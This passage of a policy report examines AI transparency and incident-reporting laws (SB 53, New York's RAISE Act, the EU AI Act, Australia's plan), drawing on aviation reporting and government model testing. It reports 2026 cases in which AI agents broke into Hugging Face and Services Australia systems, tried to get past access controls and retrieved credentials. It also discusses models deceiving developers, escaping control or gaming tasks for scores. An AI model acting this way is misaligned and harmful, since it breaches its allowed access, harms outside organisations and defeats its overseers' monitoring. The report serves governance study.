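California's legislature included an argument for information-forcing regulation in SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It found that voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was required, according to the copy in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Anthropic and a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups supported the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

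The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a model. Most of them need to include only basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

A developer whose annual revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeds $500 million must also summarise in its report its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must publish a framework that explains how it defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them and responds. Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, through weapons assistance, certain acts by a model without meaningful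 human oversight, or a model escaping control. A developer need not report tests for discrimination.

The large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their *internal* use of models, every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. This requirement is the law's closest match to Mulani and Whittlestone's proposal, because it covers models that the public cannot yet use. It still falls well short of the proposal, because developers do not have to announce a training run in advance or report its compute, and the law gives the office no express power to demand the full results behind a summary.

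Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must generally describe and justify each redaction, and keep the redacted text for five years. Keeping it would help an investigator later, but readers of the published report can see only that text was removed.

SB 53 would have given critics of Google's conduct a clearer rule, since the report is due by the day of release. But the law does not treat a model as released if a developer makes it available to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it, so a company might still argue that an "experimental" version is exempt. That argument would be hard to sustain once ordinary customers were using the model for their own work.

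The law took effect in January 2026. Early that year, the Office of Emergency Services had not released its official reporting system and was giving developers contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. In November, a year after the law passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) were still writing in *Trust but Verify* about the choices California had to make in implementing it. They thought these choices would affect AI governance elsewhere. Reports on internal use are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot easily judge how useful they are.

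New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has yet had to comply. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The act uses most of California's definitions and requires developers to publish nearly the same documents. Apart from their deadlines for reporting incidents, the two laws differ mainly in the power they give officials.

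The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets up an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. A large developer needs the office's agreement to send its summaries less often than every three months. Large developers must also file a statement naming their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office may add reporting requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. New York can therefore begin with general questions and improve them as it learns, whereas California would need its legislature to change the main duties.

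Before the RAISE Act came into force, New York amended it to cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer's first violation can cost it at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold. Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Because the laws are similar, developers do not have to prepare different documents for each state, which partly answers the complaint about burden.

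Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to describe their training data, but a separate California law, AB 2013, does. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the datasets they used, including who owns them and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law forces companies to disclose proprietary datasets, according to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*. This argument would be weaker against a duty to tell only the government, which is one reason Kolt and colleagues would keep training details from competitors.

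### The EU's power to ask

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documents on how they trained and tested the models, and to produce the documents on request. For models that pose a systemic risk, the documents must include detailed evaluation results. The European Commission may also demand any other information it needs to check that a company is complying with the act, and it has a separate power to evaluate a model itself.

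The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It sent its first binding requests for information in late August 2026. The Commission must protect trade secrets, so the public may never see much of what companies send in reply.

The main advantage of the EU rules over SB 53 is that Commission officials can ask follow-up questions. If a developer states in a summary that a model passed a test for biological weapons, officials can ask for the test. But they can ask only to check compliance, whereas Mulani and Whittlestone wanted reports that would help officials anticipate the next model and plan for it.

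| Law | Who must disclose test results | Who receives them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly genetic data | Federal government | $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal, under the Defense Production Act |
| SB 53, California | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The public, in summary; a state office for internal use | $1 million per violation |
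| RAISE Act, New York | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| AI Act, EU | Companies that sell general-purpose models, with more detail for systemic-risk models | European Commission, on request | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The incentive not to test

All these laws depend on developers having results to disclose. Kolt and colleagues worry that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some AI developers from testing rigorously, the same worry Wagner had about pollution.

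The economist Steven Shavell analysed the general problem in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994). A seller who pays to learn more about what he is selling can announce good news and hide bad news if the law lets him keep quiet. Buyers can't safely assume the worst from his silence, because he may never have looked. A duty to disclose takes this advantage away, so he has less reason to look.

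Shavell found that sellers with no duty to disclose may spend too much on information that only helps them get a better price, so he did not conclude that they should be free to stay silent. AI safety tests are a more worrying case because much of their value goes to people outside the sale. If a developer decides not to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, those people may bear most of the loss.

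An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A developer earns 100 from a model it has not tested. A test costs 1 and brings the developer a private benefit of 5, perhaps because its engineers use the results to improve the product. The result has a 0.2 probability of being bad, and if the developer has to disclose a bad result, its earnings fall to 40.

| Rule | Without the test | With the test | Choice |
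|---|---|---|---|
| Free to stay silent | 100 | 100 − 1 + 5 = 104 | Test |
| Disclosure duty | 100 | (0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 40) − 1 + 5 = 92 | Don't test |
| Disclosure duty and testing duty, expected penalty of 10 | 90 | 92 | Test |

A developer will test its model if it is free to hide a bad result. If the law requires it to disclose test results but not to run the test, it won't test, and the government learns nothing. If the law also requires the test, the developer will run it as long as the expected penalty for skipping it is above 8. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if that chance is one in four, the fine would have to exceed 32.

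The example assumes that the developer cares only about its average profit, obeys the disclosure duty once it has a result, cannot fix the fault, and loses nothing if the model later causes harm. It also assumes that customers pay as much for an untested model as for one that passed. Dropping any of these assumptions can change the answer.

If customers distrusted untested models enough that one earned less than 92, the disclosure duty would no longer discourage testing. A law could encourage this distrust cheaply by making developers publish a list of the standard tests they had not run. Testing would also be worthwhile if the developer could repair a fault for less than 20 and then sell the model at full price. Liability for harm would make ignorance less attractive if it covered dangers the developer did not know about.

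The duty discourages testing in this example because the developer loses 60 from a bad result. If that loss were below 20, the developer would test even under the duty. The developer would probably lose less by reporting a bad result confidentially to a government body than by publishing it, which favours the kind of scheme that Mulani and Whittlestone designed. The liability protection that Kolt and colleagues suggest would also reduce the loss, but might weaken injured people's claims.

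The private benefit also varies a lot between tests. It is smallest for tests that can only bring bad news, which are the ones a government would most like to see.

SB 53 partly deals with this problem, because it requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. If a developer's framework promises to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, skipping the test is a violation. In effect, the law requires developers to run the tests they commit to, so legislators don't have to choose the tests themselves.

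However, it is a weak one. If 100 in the example stands for $500 million, the expected penalty has to exceed $40 million, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's original maximum of $30 million would also have been too low. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover would be $15 million for a developer that earned all its revenue from this one model, though far more for a company the size of Google. A lawsuit by California's attorney general would also damage a developer's reputation. But a developer that wants to avoid a test can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

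## Duties to report incidents

A developer can publish every test result the law requires and still be surprised by what its model does. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI told the Australian government in September, though no law required it to.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits. A *near miss* is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. An *internal safety finding* is something a developer learns about a model without any such event, usually from a test. For example, the developer may find that the model breaks the rules of a task when doing so earns a better score. Incident duties cover events, while disclosure duties mostly cover findings.

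It can be hard to tell an incident from a near miss. OpenAI's review of its own records found activity on the systems of four Australian public bodies, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). At Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, an agent gained access it should not have had. That was an incident, even though OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read anyone's medical records. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get past access controls and failed. This looks like a near miss, but arguably an agent exceeds its limits as soon as it tries. A statute has to settle such questions, because a company that can choose the category may choose the one it doesn't have to report.

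### How aviation learns from single events

Supporters of incident reporting often take aviation as their model. In Britain, pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and several other groups must report within 72 hours certain kinds of event that endangered an aircraft or could have. Their employer then has another 72 hours to pass the report to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates the industry. If the event points to a safety risk, the employer must also analyse it and send the CAA its preliminary results within 30 days. A separate body, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, investigates accidents and serious incidents. Its only purpose is to prevent them from happening again, and it does not decide who was to blame.

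An invented case shows how a duty to report incidents produces knowledge. A pilot reports that a warning light stayed dark when it should have come on. The airline's engineers find a cracked connector and replace it, which makes one aircraft safer. But the CAA also receives reports from other airlines, and if its analysts find five more cracked connectors of the same make, it can have every aircraft with that part inspected. The system can fail if the pilot misses the fault or doesn't report it, if the engineers don't investigate, or if the CAA doesn't pool the reports and get the airlines to change their practice.

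In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

A pilot may not want to tell her airline that she nearly fell asleep. Britain has therefore had a separate confidential reporting scheme since 1982, now called CHIRP and run by an independent charity. CHIRP asks for the reporter's name so that it can check the account, but does not share the name without permission. If the reporter agrees, CHIRP raises the problem with the airline or the CAA. It also publishes lessons from the reports, with identifying details removed.

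An AI scheme could copy most of this, but incidents would be harder to detect. A pilot usually knows about a near miss. When an AI agent breaks into a website during a training run, there may be no human witness, so someone has to search the developer's records to find out.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposal

In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued that the government needed a reporting system for AI. Shaffer Shane wrote in *AI incident reporting* that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014. Some British regulators would collect reports in their own fields, but he thought they would probably miss new kinds of harm from frontier AI. The science department lacked a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents.

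He worried about several kinds of incident. The most capable models might discriminate against people or, as agents, pursue goals that nobody gave them. The government's own systems might wrongly cut off someone's benefits. Criminals might use a model to spread disinformation or develop a biological weapon. AI companions and therapists might give dangerous advice to people who trusted them.

Incident reports would help officials see how AI was causing harm in practice and adjust regulation in response. Officials could also respond quickly to a major incident and then investigate its causes, and AISI could use small failures as early warnings of larger ones. In Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*, Shaffer Shane said that the lack of an incident reporting system left the government "blind to the incidents that are emerging from AI's use".

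He proposed three immediate steps, none of which required developers to report anything. The government would begin by reporting incidents in its own use of AI, perhaps by extending the standard it already used to publish details of its algorithms. It would ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps were. The department would build a team to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database. Like the government, he wanted officials to learn more before they designed the full system, but he wanted them to start collecting reports while they learned.

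The count of 10,000 incidents shows that a government can learn a lot from newspapers, but journalists can only report failures that someone has noticed and is willing to discuss. A list compiled from the news would have missed the Medicare breach for three months.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) studied reporting systems in other industries and recommended a mixed system for the United States. Companies would have to report some incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the public could report what they saw. The events of 2026 gave some support to including the public, because the first person to notice a breach may work for the victim.

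### Three breaches in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems, in an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to the technical report it published in August. A duty on OpenAI to report what it knew would have achieved nothing in the first days, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved.

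OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, and it found that its models had reached the internet during some of them and compromised the systems of three organisations (Mondaq, 2026). The details it released suggest that Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about the test environment, and that the models had not deliberately escaped. The tests dated back to April, according to an Anadolu Agency report of July 2026, so some of the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months.

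OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its older records, covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Victim | When the breach happened | When the developer found out | When people outside the developer found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, when the victim announced it |
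| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | July | By 30 July, when Anthropic announced it |
| Services Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, when OpenAI sent an email |

Each discovery led to the next. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI traced it, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look, and OpenAI's wider search found the Australian case. This is good evidence that pooling incident reports works for AI as it does for aircraft, since a report about one company's agents led another company to discover what its own models had done.

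It is also evidence for the voluntary approach, because no AI law forced either developer to publish. But it started with a victim, Hugging Face, that could detect an unusual attack. Services Australia noticed nothing for almost three months. There is no way to know how long OpenAI would have taken to look if Hugging Face had been equally unaware.

### Delay in detecting and delay in telling

The agent got into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. By Australian dates, OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency, making 83 in all. (Counting from the Californian date to the Australian one gives 84.)

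A duty to report promptly after discovery can shorten only the 29 days. The table shows how long the government would have waited if the deadlines in several laws and proposals had applied to this breach and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Days from breach to report |
|---|---|---|
| No duty, as in 2026 | None | 83 |
| SB 53, California | 15 days | 69 |
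| AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in the US House | 7 days | 61 |
| EU code of practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 59 |
| RAISE Act, New York | 72 hours | 57 |
| Report on the day of discovery | None | 54 |

Even the fastest possible report would have reached the government almost eight weeks after the breach. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required the report 12 days earlier than California's 15-day deadline.

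Those days can still matter. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between somebody finding a weakness and attackers exploiting it had narrowed from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If that is roughly right, a weakness that OpenAI knew about and Services Australia did not was a danger on each of the 29 days. Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, five days after the email.

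OpenAI and the government were each partly at fault for that last delay. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours. They then took several days to confirm the weakness. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI had reported it. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, but Head Topics does not suggest that Altman knew of the breach at the time. OpenAI later admitted that it had handled the notification badly, and apologised.

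A reporting law can easily avoid some of these problems by naming an office that must receive reports and act on them at any hour.

The email also shows why one report may not be enough. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. In the later statement that IT-Online describes, the company said the model had retrieved credentials. First reports are often wrong because companies write them before they have finished investigating. The EU code deals with this by requiring updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

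### Making developers look

A legal duty to report that begins when a company discovers an incident can discourage it from looking, because a developer that never searches its records has nothing to report. A duty to disclose test results can discourage testing for the same reason. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by making the duty begin when the developer *should* have known about the incident, but an investigator would then have to work out what a careful company would have noticed.

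A more direct solution is to require monitoring. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor their models during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The amendment would have covered the stage at which all three breaches happened. OpenAI was already building better monitoring, so the rule would have required little extra work from it.

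A monitoring duty is a heavier burden on a developer than a reporting duty. Someone has to decide which behaviour should raise an alarm, and a developer with billions of runs needs software to check them. That software will miss some incidents and raise many false alarms. The burden is easiest to justify for agents that can reach the internet, since they can harm people outside the company. Monitoring a model after release would mean searching customers' conversations, which raises privacy concerns that monitoring training runs mostly does not.

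Monitoring would have had the largest effect on the Medicare case. If OpenAI had detected the breach within two days and then taken the full 15 days that SB 53 allows, Australia would have known after 17 days, 40 days sooner than under New York's deadline without monitoring.

### What the laws count as an incident

A reporting deadline applies only to incidents the law covers. California told journalists that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

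SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, and the second is a developer's loss of control of a model with the same result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

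None of the three breaches of 2026 is known to have injured anyone or caused catastrophic damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that the incidents leading developers had recently disclosed involved neither widespread deaths nor losses above a billion dollars. The deception category comes closest to covering the Hugging Face attack, but a company can dispute whether the attack met either of the category's two conditions. As far as is publicly known, SB 53 did not require a report of any of the three breaches.

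If an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days from discovery to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that the deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

People outside the state government cannot tell how many reports, if any, developers filed in the law's first year. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office does not have to publish its first annual summary, with companies' names removed, until January 2027.

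Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thought Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. It would have given developers 72 hours to report events such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. An event would have counted even if no one was hurt, as long as it demonstrably increased the risk of very serious harm. The Hugging Face attack fits this description better, although OpenAI could still have disputed that it increased that risk.

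SB 53's narrow definition is defensible because a small office would soon stop reading reports carefully if it received one every time an agent ignored an instruction. Death and injury are also easy to recognise, whereas legislators in 2025 could not easily say which other misbehaviour mattered. But a system that waits for injuries loses much of what makes aviation reporting useful, since near misses are far more common than crashes and airlines can learn from them without anyone dying. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still needs to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents.

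The EU requires developers to report a broader range of incidents. Under its AI Act, developers of models that pose a systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice that helps them comply sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, including to health or property. A serious hack can therefore be reportable even if it injures no one. However, the Medicare breach involved an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it is unclear whether the act covers models that are never put on the European market.

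American federal proposals differ over who should set the thresholds for reporting. The House bill, introduced by Nathaniel Moran, would leave them to the Commerce Department, which would consult developers and other experts, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department could change them as it learned more. The draft bill that Anthropic gave to members of Congress would require developers to report major incidents. It would also require registered outside evaluators to report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours, so the government would not depend only on developers for information. But Baker Botts notes that the draft would override some state laws on incident reporting.

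Britain had no comparable duty when these breaches happened. If an agent had broken into a British government website, its developer would not have had to report it. The body that ran the website might have had to report the breach to the Information Commissioner within 72 hours, but only if the breach involved personal data and the body knew about it.

### Australia's plan

The Medicare breach led the Australian government to order a rapid review by several agencies under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. On 10 November 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 of its recommendations and announced mandatory notification of AI incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says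 they acknowledged that such reporting was voluntary at the time.

According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the review recommended considering a duty to report "misaligned behaviour" and cyber incidents involving agents within a set time. It also recommended that the government explore legal protections for companies that report incidents, near misses or weaknesses in computer systems. A new regulator would enforce the reporting duty with penalties, and the country's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The plan also includes independent evaluation of models and other safety requirements, so the law would do more than gather information.

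This should cover a case like Medicare, since a model's behaviour can be misaligned without injuring anyone. However, "misaligned behaviour" could include almost anything a developer did not intend, from an agent hacking a hospital to a chatbot ignoring a request to be brief. The government had not yet said which companies must report, which incidents they must report, or how quickly. It planned to introduce the legislation in 2027.

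Britain could learn from the order of these events. Australia had set up an AI Safety Institute in early 2026, but the institute played no part in discovering the breach. It could not have tested the agent for this behaviour without access to an internal model that OpenAI never planned to release. The Australian government proposed the reporting duty after an incident revealed gaps in its knowledge, as a government that prefers to learn before legislating might do. The incident did little harm because the files were not very sensitive.

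The Australian government's own record shows that a legal deadline does not ensure prompt reporting. Services Australia must notify the country's privacy regulator of serious data breaches. It reported 165 breaches between 2018–19 and 2024–25, 117 of them at least 50 days after becoming aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* says that the agency processed only 27 percent of confirmed breaches within the required time over roughly the same period. OpenAI, which had no duty to report, reported the Medicare breach about 29 days after documenting it.

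The comparison is not entirely fair. In many of the agency's breaches, criminals tricked its customers into revealing their login details. The agency also had to work through many cases, while OpenAI chose when to report one. A company facing large fines might also be more punctual than a public agency. Still, legislators cannot assume that a statutory deadline will produce reports on time.

### Fear of blame

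Requiring companies to report incidents may also make people less willing to report them. Engineers already have legal reasons not to write failures down, and a company that fears punishment may decide that an ambiguous event was not an incident. Harsher penalties for the failure itself strengthen this incentive.

American aviation provides some evidence for this worry. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for pilots and controllers to report safety problems. Many distrusted it because the FAA could also punish them, so NASA, which had no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976. The FAA also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them to NASA within 10 days.

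A 2001 Danish law made it an offence for air traffic controllers not to report incidents, but gave them confidentiality and protection from punishment for what they reported. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, said it received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Incidents had presumably not become 65 times more common, so most had previously gone unreported. Because the law combined protection with compulsion, the increase cannot show how much each contributed, but it does show that the two can work together.

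Similarly, British aviation law generally protects people who report honest mistakes, but not those who broke the rules deliberately or ignored an obvious and serious risk.

These examples mostly concern individuals who could lose their jobs or licences. AI developers are companies with lawyers, investors and competitors, and may respond differently. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their breaches without any promise of immunity, which suggests that fear of blame does not always prevent reporting, but a company that kept quiet would not appear in this evidence.

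The nearest equivalent for companies is a *limited-use* protection. Since 2024, Australian law has restricted how officials may use what a company voluntarily tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, about a cyber incident. Officials can use the information to respond to the attack, but regulators generally cannot use it to penalise the company. A regulator that obtains the same facts elsewhere can still act on them.

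On 12 October an Australian parliamentary committee recommended expanding these protections for frontier AI companies, and the rapid review called for the government to explore something similar. But Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement of its safety plan did not mention such protections. Head Topics reported that companies that notified the government in time were expected to receive some protection from penalties. The government was also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by a model. A company whose report might reveal that it had committed a crime would want to know exactly what the protection covered before reporting.

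Confidential reporting makes it harder to share lessons in AI than in aviation. CHIRP can publish a pilot's story without identifying the pilot because Britain has thousands of them. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so readers could often guess which company had reported an incident, and removing enough detail to prevent this might also remove the lesson. OpenAI's public disclosure of its breach led Anthropic to search its own records. If OpenAI had instead reported confidentially to one government, Anthropic might not have searched unless officials had quickly warned other developers.

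Government bodies also have reasons to want secrecy. After OpenAI's email, the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask the company to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. A short delay in publishing can be sensible while staff fix a weakness, but a government embarrassed by a breach may want a longer one. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the office that receives the reports to warn other developers immediately and publish an account once the weakness is fixed.

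## Legal power to test models

A government that relies on incident reports learns of a dangerous behaviour only after a model has shown it. Outside testers may find the behaviour before the model is released, but in Britain they need the developer's consent to test it. Critics want a law that removes this requirement. The law's effect would depend partly on how much access it gave testers, which could range from a login alone to the developer's own files.

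### Levels of access

At the lowest level of access, testers send a model questions and read its answers, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another. This is enough to show that a model can do something harmful, since one clear success proves it, but showing that a model is safe is much harder. If testers send 1,000 requests for dangerous help and the model refuses them all, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it would comply with fewer than about 0.3 percent of such requests, or 3,000 in a million. Real attackers also keep trying requests until one works, rather than choosing them at random.

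Refusals are hard to interpret as well. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a virus may be unable to, or its developer may have trained it to refuse. To find out which, testers need a version without safeguards (the filters and training that make a model refuse). If that version can't explain it either, breaking the safeguards matters much less. If it can, public safety depends on the safeguards, so testers should also attack the ordinary version to see how hard they are to break.

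With a copy of the weights, testers can train the model further to bring out abilities that their questions missed, and can study the calculations inside it. This access matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can use further training to remove the safeguards. If the developer plans to keep the weights secret, a second copy gives spies another place to steal them from. The developer can instead run the testers' experiments on its own computers, but then the testers must trust the developer to run them properly.

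Access to a model's training data helps testers interpret their results. If the data contained a test's questions, a high score is weak evidence of ability, because the model may have memorised the answers. Testers who find laboratory methods for making pathogens in the data also know to check whether the model can supply them. But nobody can work out what a model has learned just by reading its training data, so testers still have to question the model.

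A developer's internal records show what it found in its own tests, what it changed afterwards and what its models did inside the company. AISI could have tested a finished OpenAI model for months without discovering that an agent had opened Medicare's files.

Each further level of access puts a greater burden on the developer. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper by six researchers and policy advisers, accepted that some evaluations might need access to training data or model weights, but called for clear reasons for any access beyond an API. It raised concerns about security and about precedent, since other governments might demand a company's most valuable secrets if Britain did.

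### What testers could see in 2024

In 2023 the government asked for at least the level of access the public had, but not for model weights. Testers seem to have got little more than that minimum at first. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), published six months after AISI's launch, reported that testers usually prompted a model through an API and could not examine its training data. The report drew on conversations with dozens of AI evaluation specialists from companies, universities and civil society.

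They argued that without the data it was very hard to tell whether a model had unforeseen dangerous abilities or whether the developer could have done more to prevent them. They also feared a "bait-and-switch", in which AISI tests one version and the public gets another, perhaps with weaker safety features.

A law could reduce this risk by requiring developers to identify the version they submit and report later changes. Checking that the weights are the same is easy, since a computer can calculate a short fingerprint that changes if any of the weights do. The filters, instructions and tools around the model are harder to track because developers adjust them all the time.

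The Ada Lovelace Institute also had a more basic objection, which would remain however much access testers had. A medicines regulator knows roughly who will take a new drug and why, but someone testing a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a business will use it to draft emails or to advise patients, so the test can't show that the eventual product is safe. A larger study by the same institute later that year, described in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, recommended tests designed for particular settings, such as healthcare. The objection is weaker for the dangers AISI was mainly set up to study. Officials need to know whether a model can give a terrorist serious help with a biological weapon, regardless of what products other companies build on it.

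In *Safety first?*, the institute called for a law to compel access to models, training data and documents, including estimates of energy and water use and information about working conditions. It also wanted AISI and other regulators to be able to block unsafe releases, and called evaluation "meaningless" without that power. "Meaningless" is too strong if the purpose is to learn, since ministers can use a test result to warn the public or write a better law even if they can't stop the model's release.

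### The promises of 2023 and the dispute over them

In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government early access to their models. At Bletchley that November, Sunak announced that governments and a larger group of companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released".

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies were not giving AISI access to their models before release. According to four people close to the matter, OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having let AISI test them. Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March, also without a test by AISI. Only Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had given AISI access, according to a summary of the report in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

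Anthropic's Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". He said Anthropic was working with AISI on how governments might do it. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American AI Safety Institute. Sources at other developers said testing could leak trade secrets or delay a release.

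A law or a detailed contract could help with Clark's difficulty by specifying what the company must provide and when. A law would not satisfy Clegg, who did not want any separate British process.

One participant in an online discussion wrote that people at AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic had privately called the report very wrong and said that DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models early. This claim is anonymous and second-hand, but it could be true. Developers keep unreleased models secret, so outsiders could easily assume that a confidential test never happened.

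The following month, the chair of the AI Security Institute (AISI), Ian Hogarth, wrote in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that AISI had tested a frontier model before its deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. He did not say which model it was or how many companies had gone beyond discussion, so his statement did not settle the matter. If the model was DeepMind's, his account is compatible with Politico's.

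*Safety first?* repeated that three of the four main developers had failed to give access, but it cited "recent reporting", so it isn't independent confirmation. That May, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that AISI had been unable to get access to some developers' models, which is better support for the central claim.

It is also unclear whether the companies broke a promise. Readers who checked the published summary of the Bletchley session found no commitment by any named company to submit its future models to AISI. One commenter on the Center for AI Safety newsletter concluded that there had probably been an informal agreement, and that the developers had violated its spirit but not any specific written commitment. The commenter also noted that the companies had not denied making a commitment when journalists asked.

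The government had described its access to models as an agreement, but outsiders could not tell what would count as breaking it. To make access a legal duty, legislators would have had to specify which models it covered, how long before release a company must hand them over, and in what form. A contract could set the same terms without an act of Parliament, if the developer agreed to sign it.

### What AISI has learned by agreement

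AISI's access improved after this dispute. By April 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with pre-release access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. These are only the models officials have named, so the full number is probably higher.

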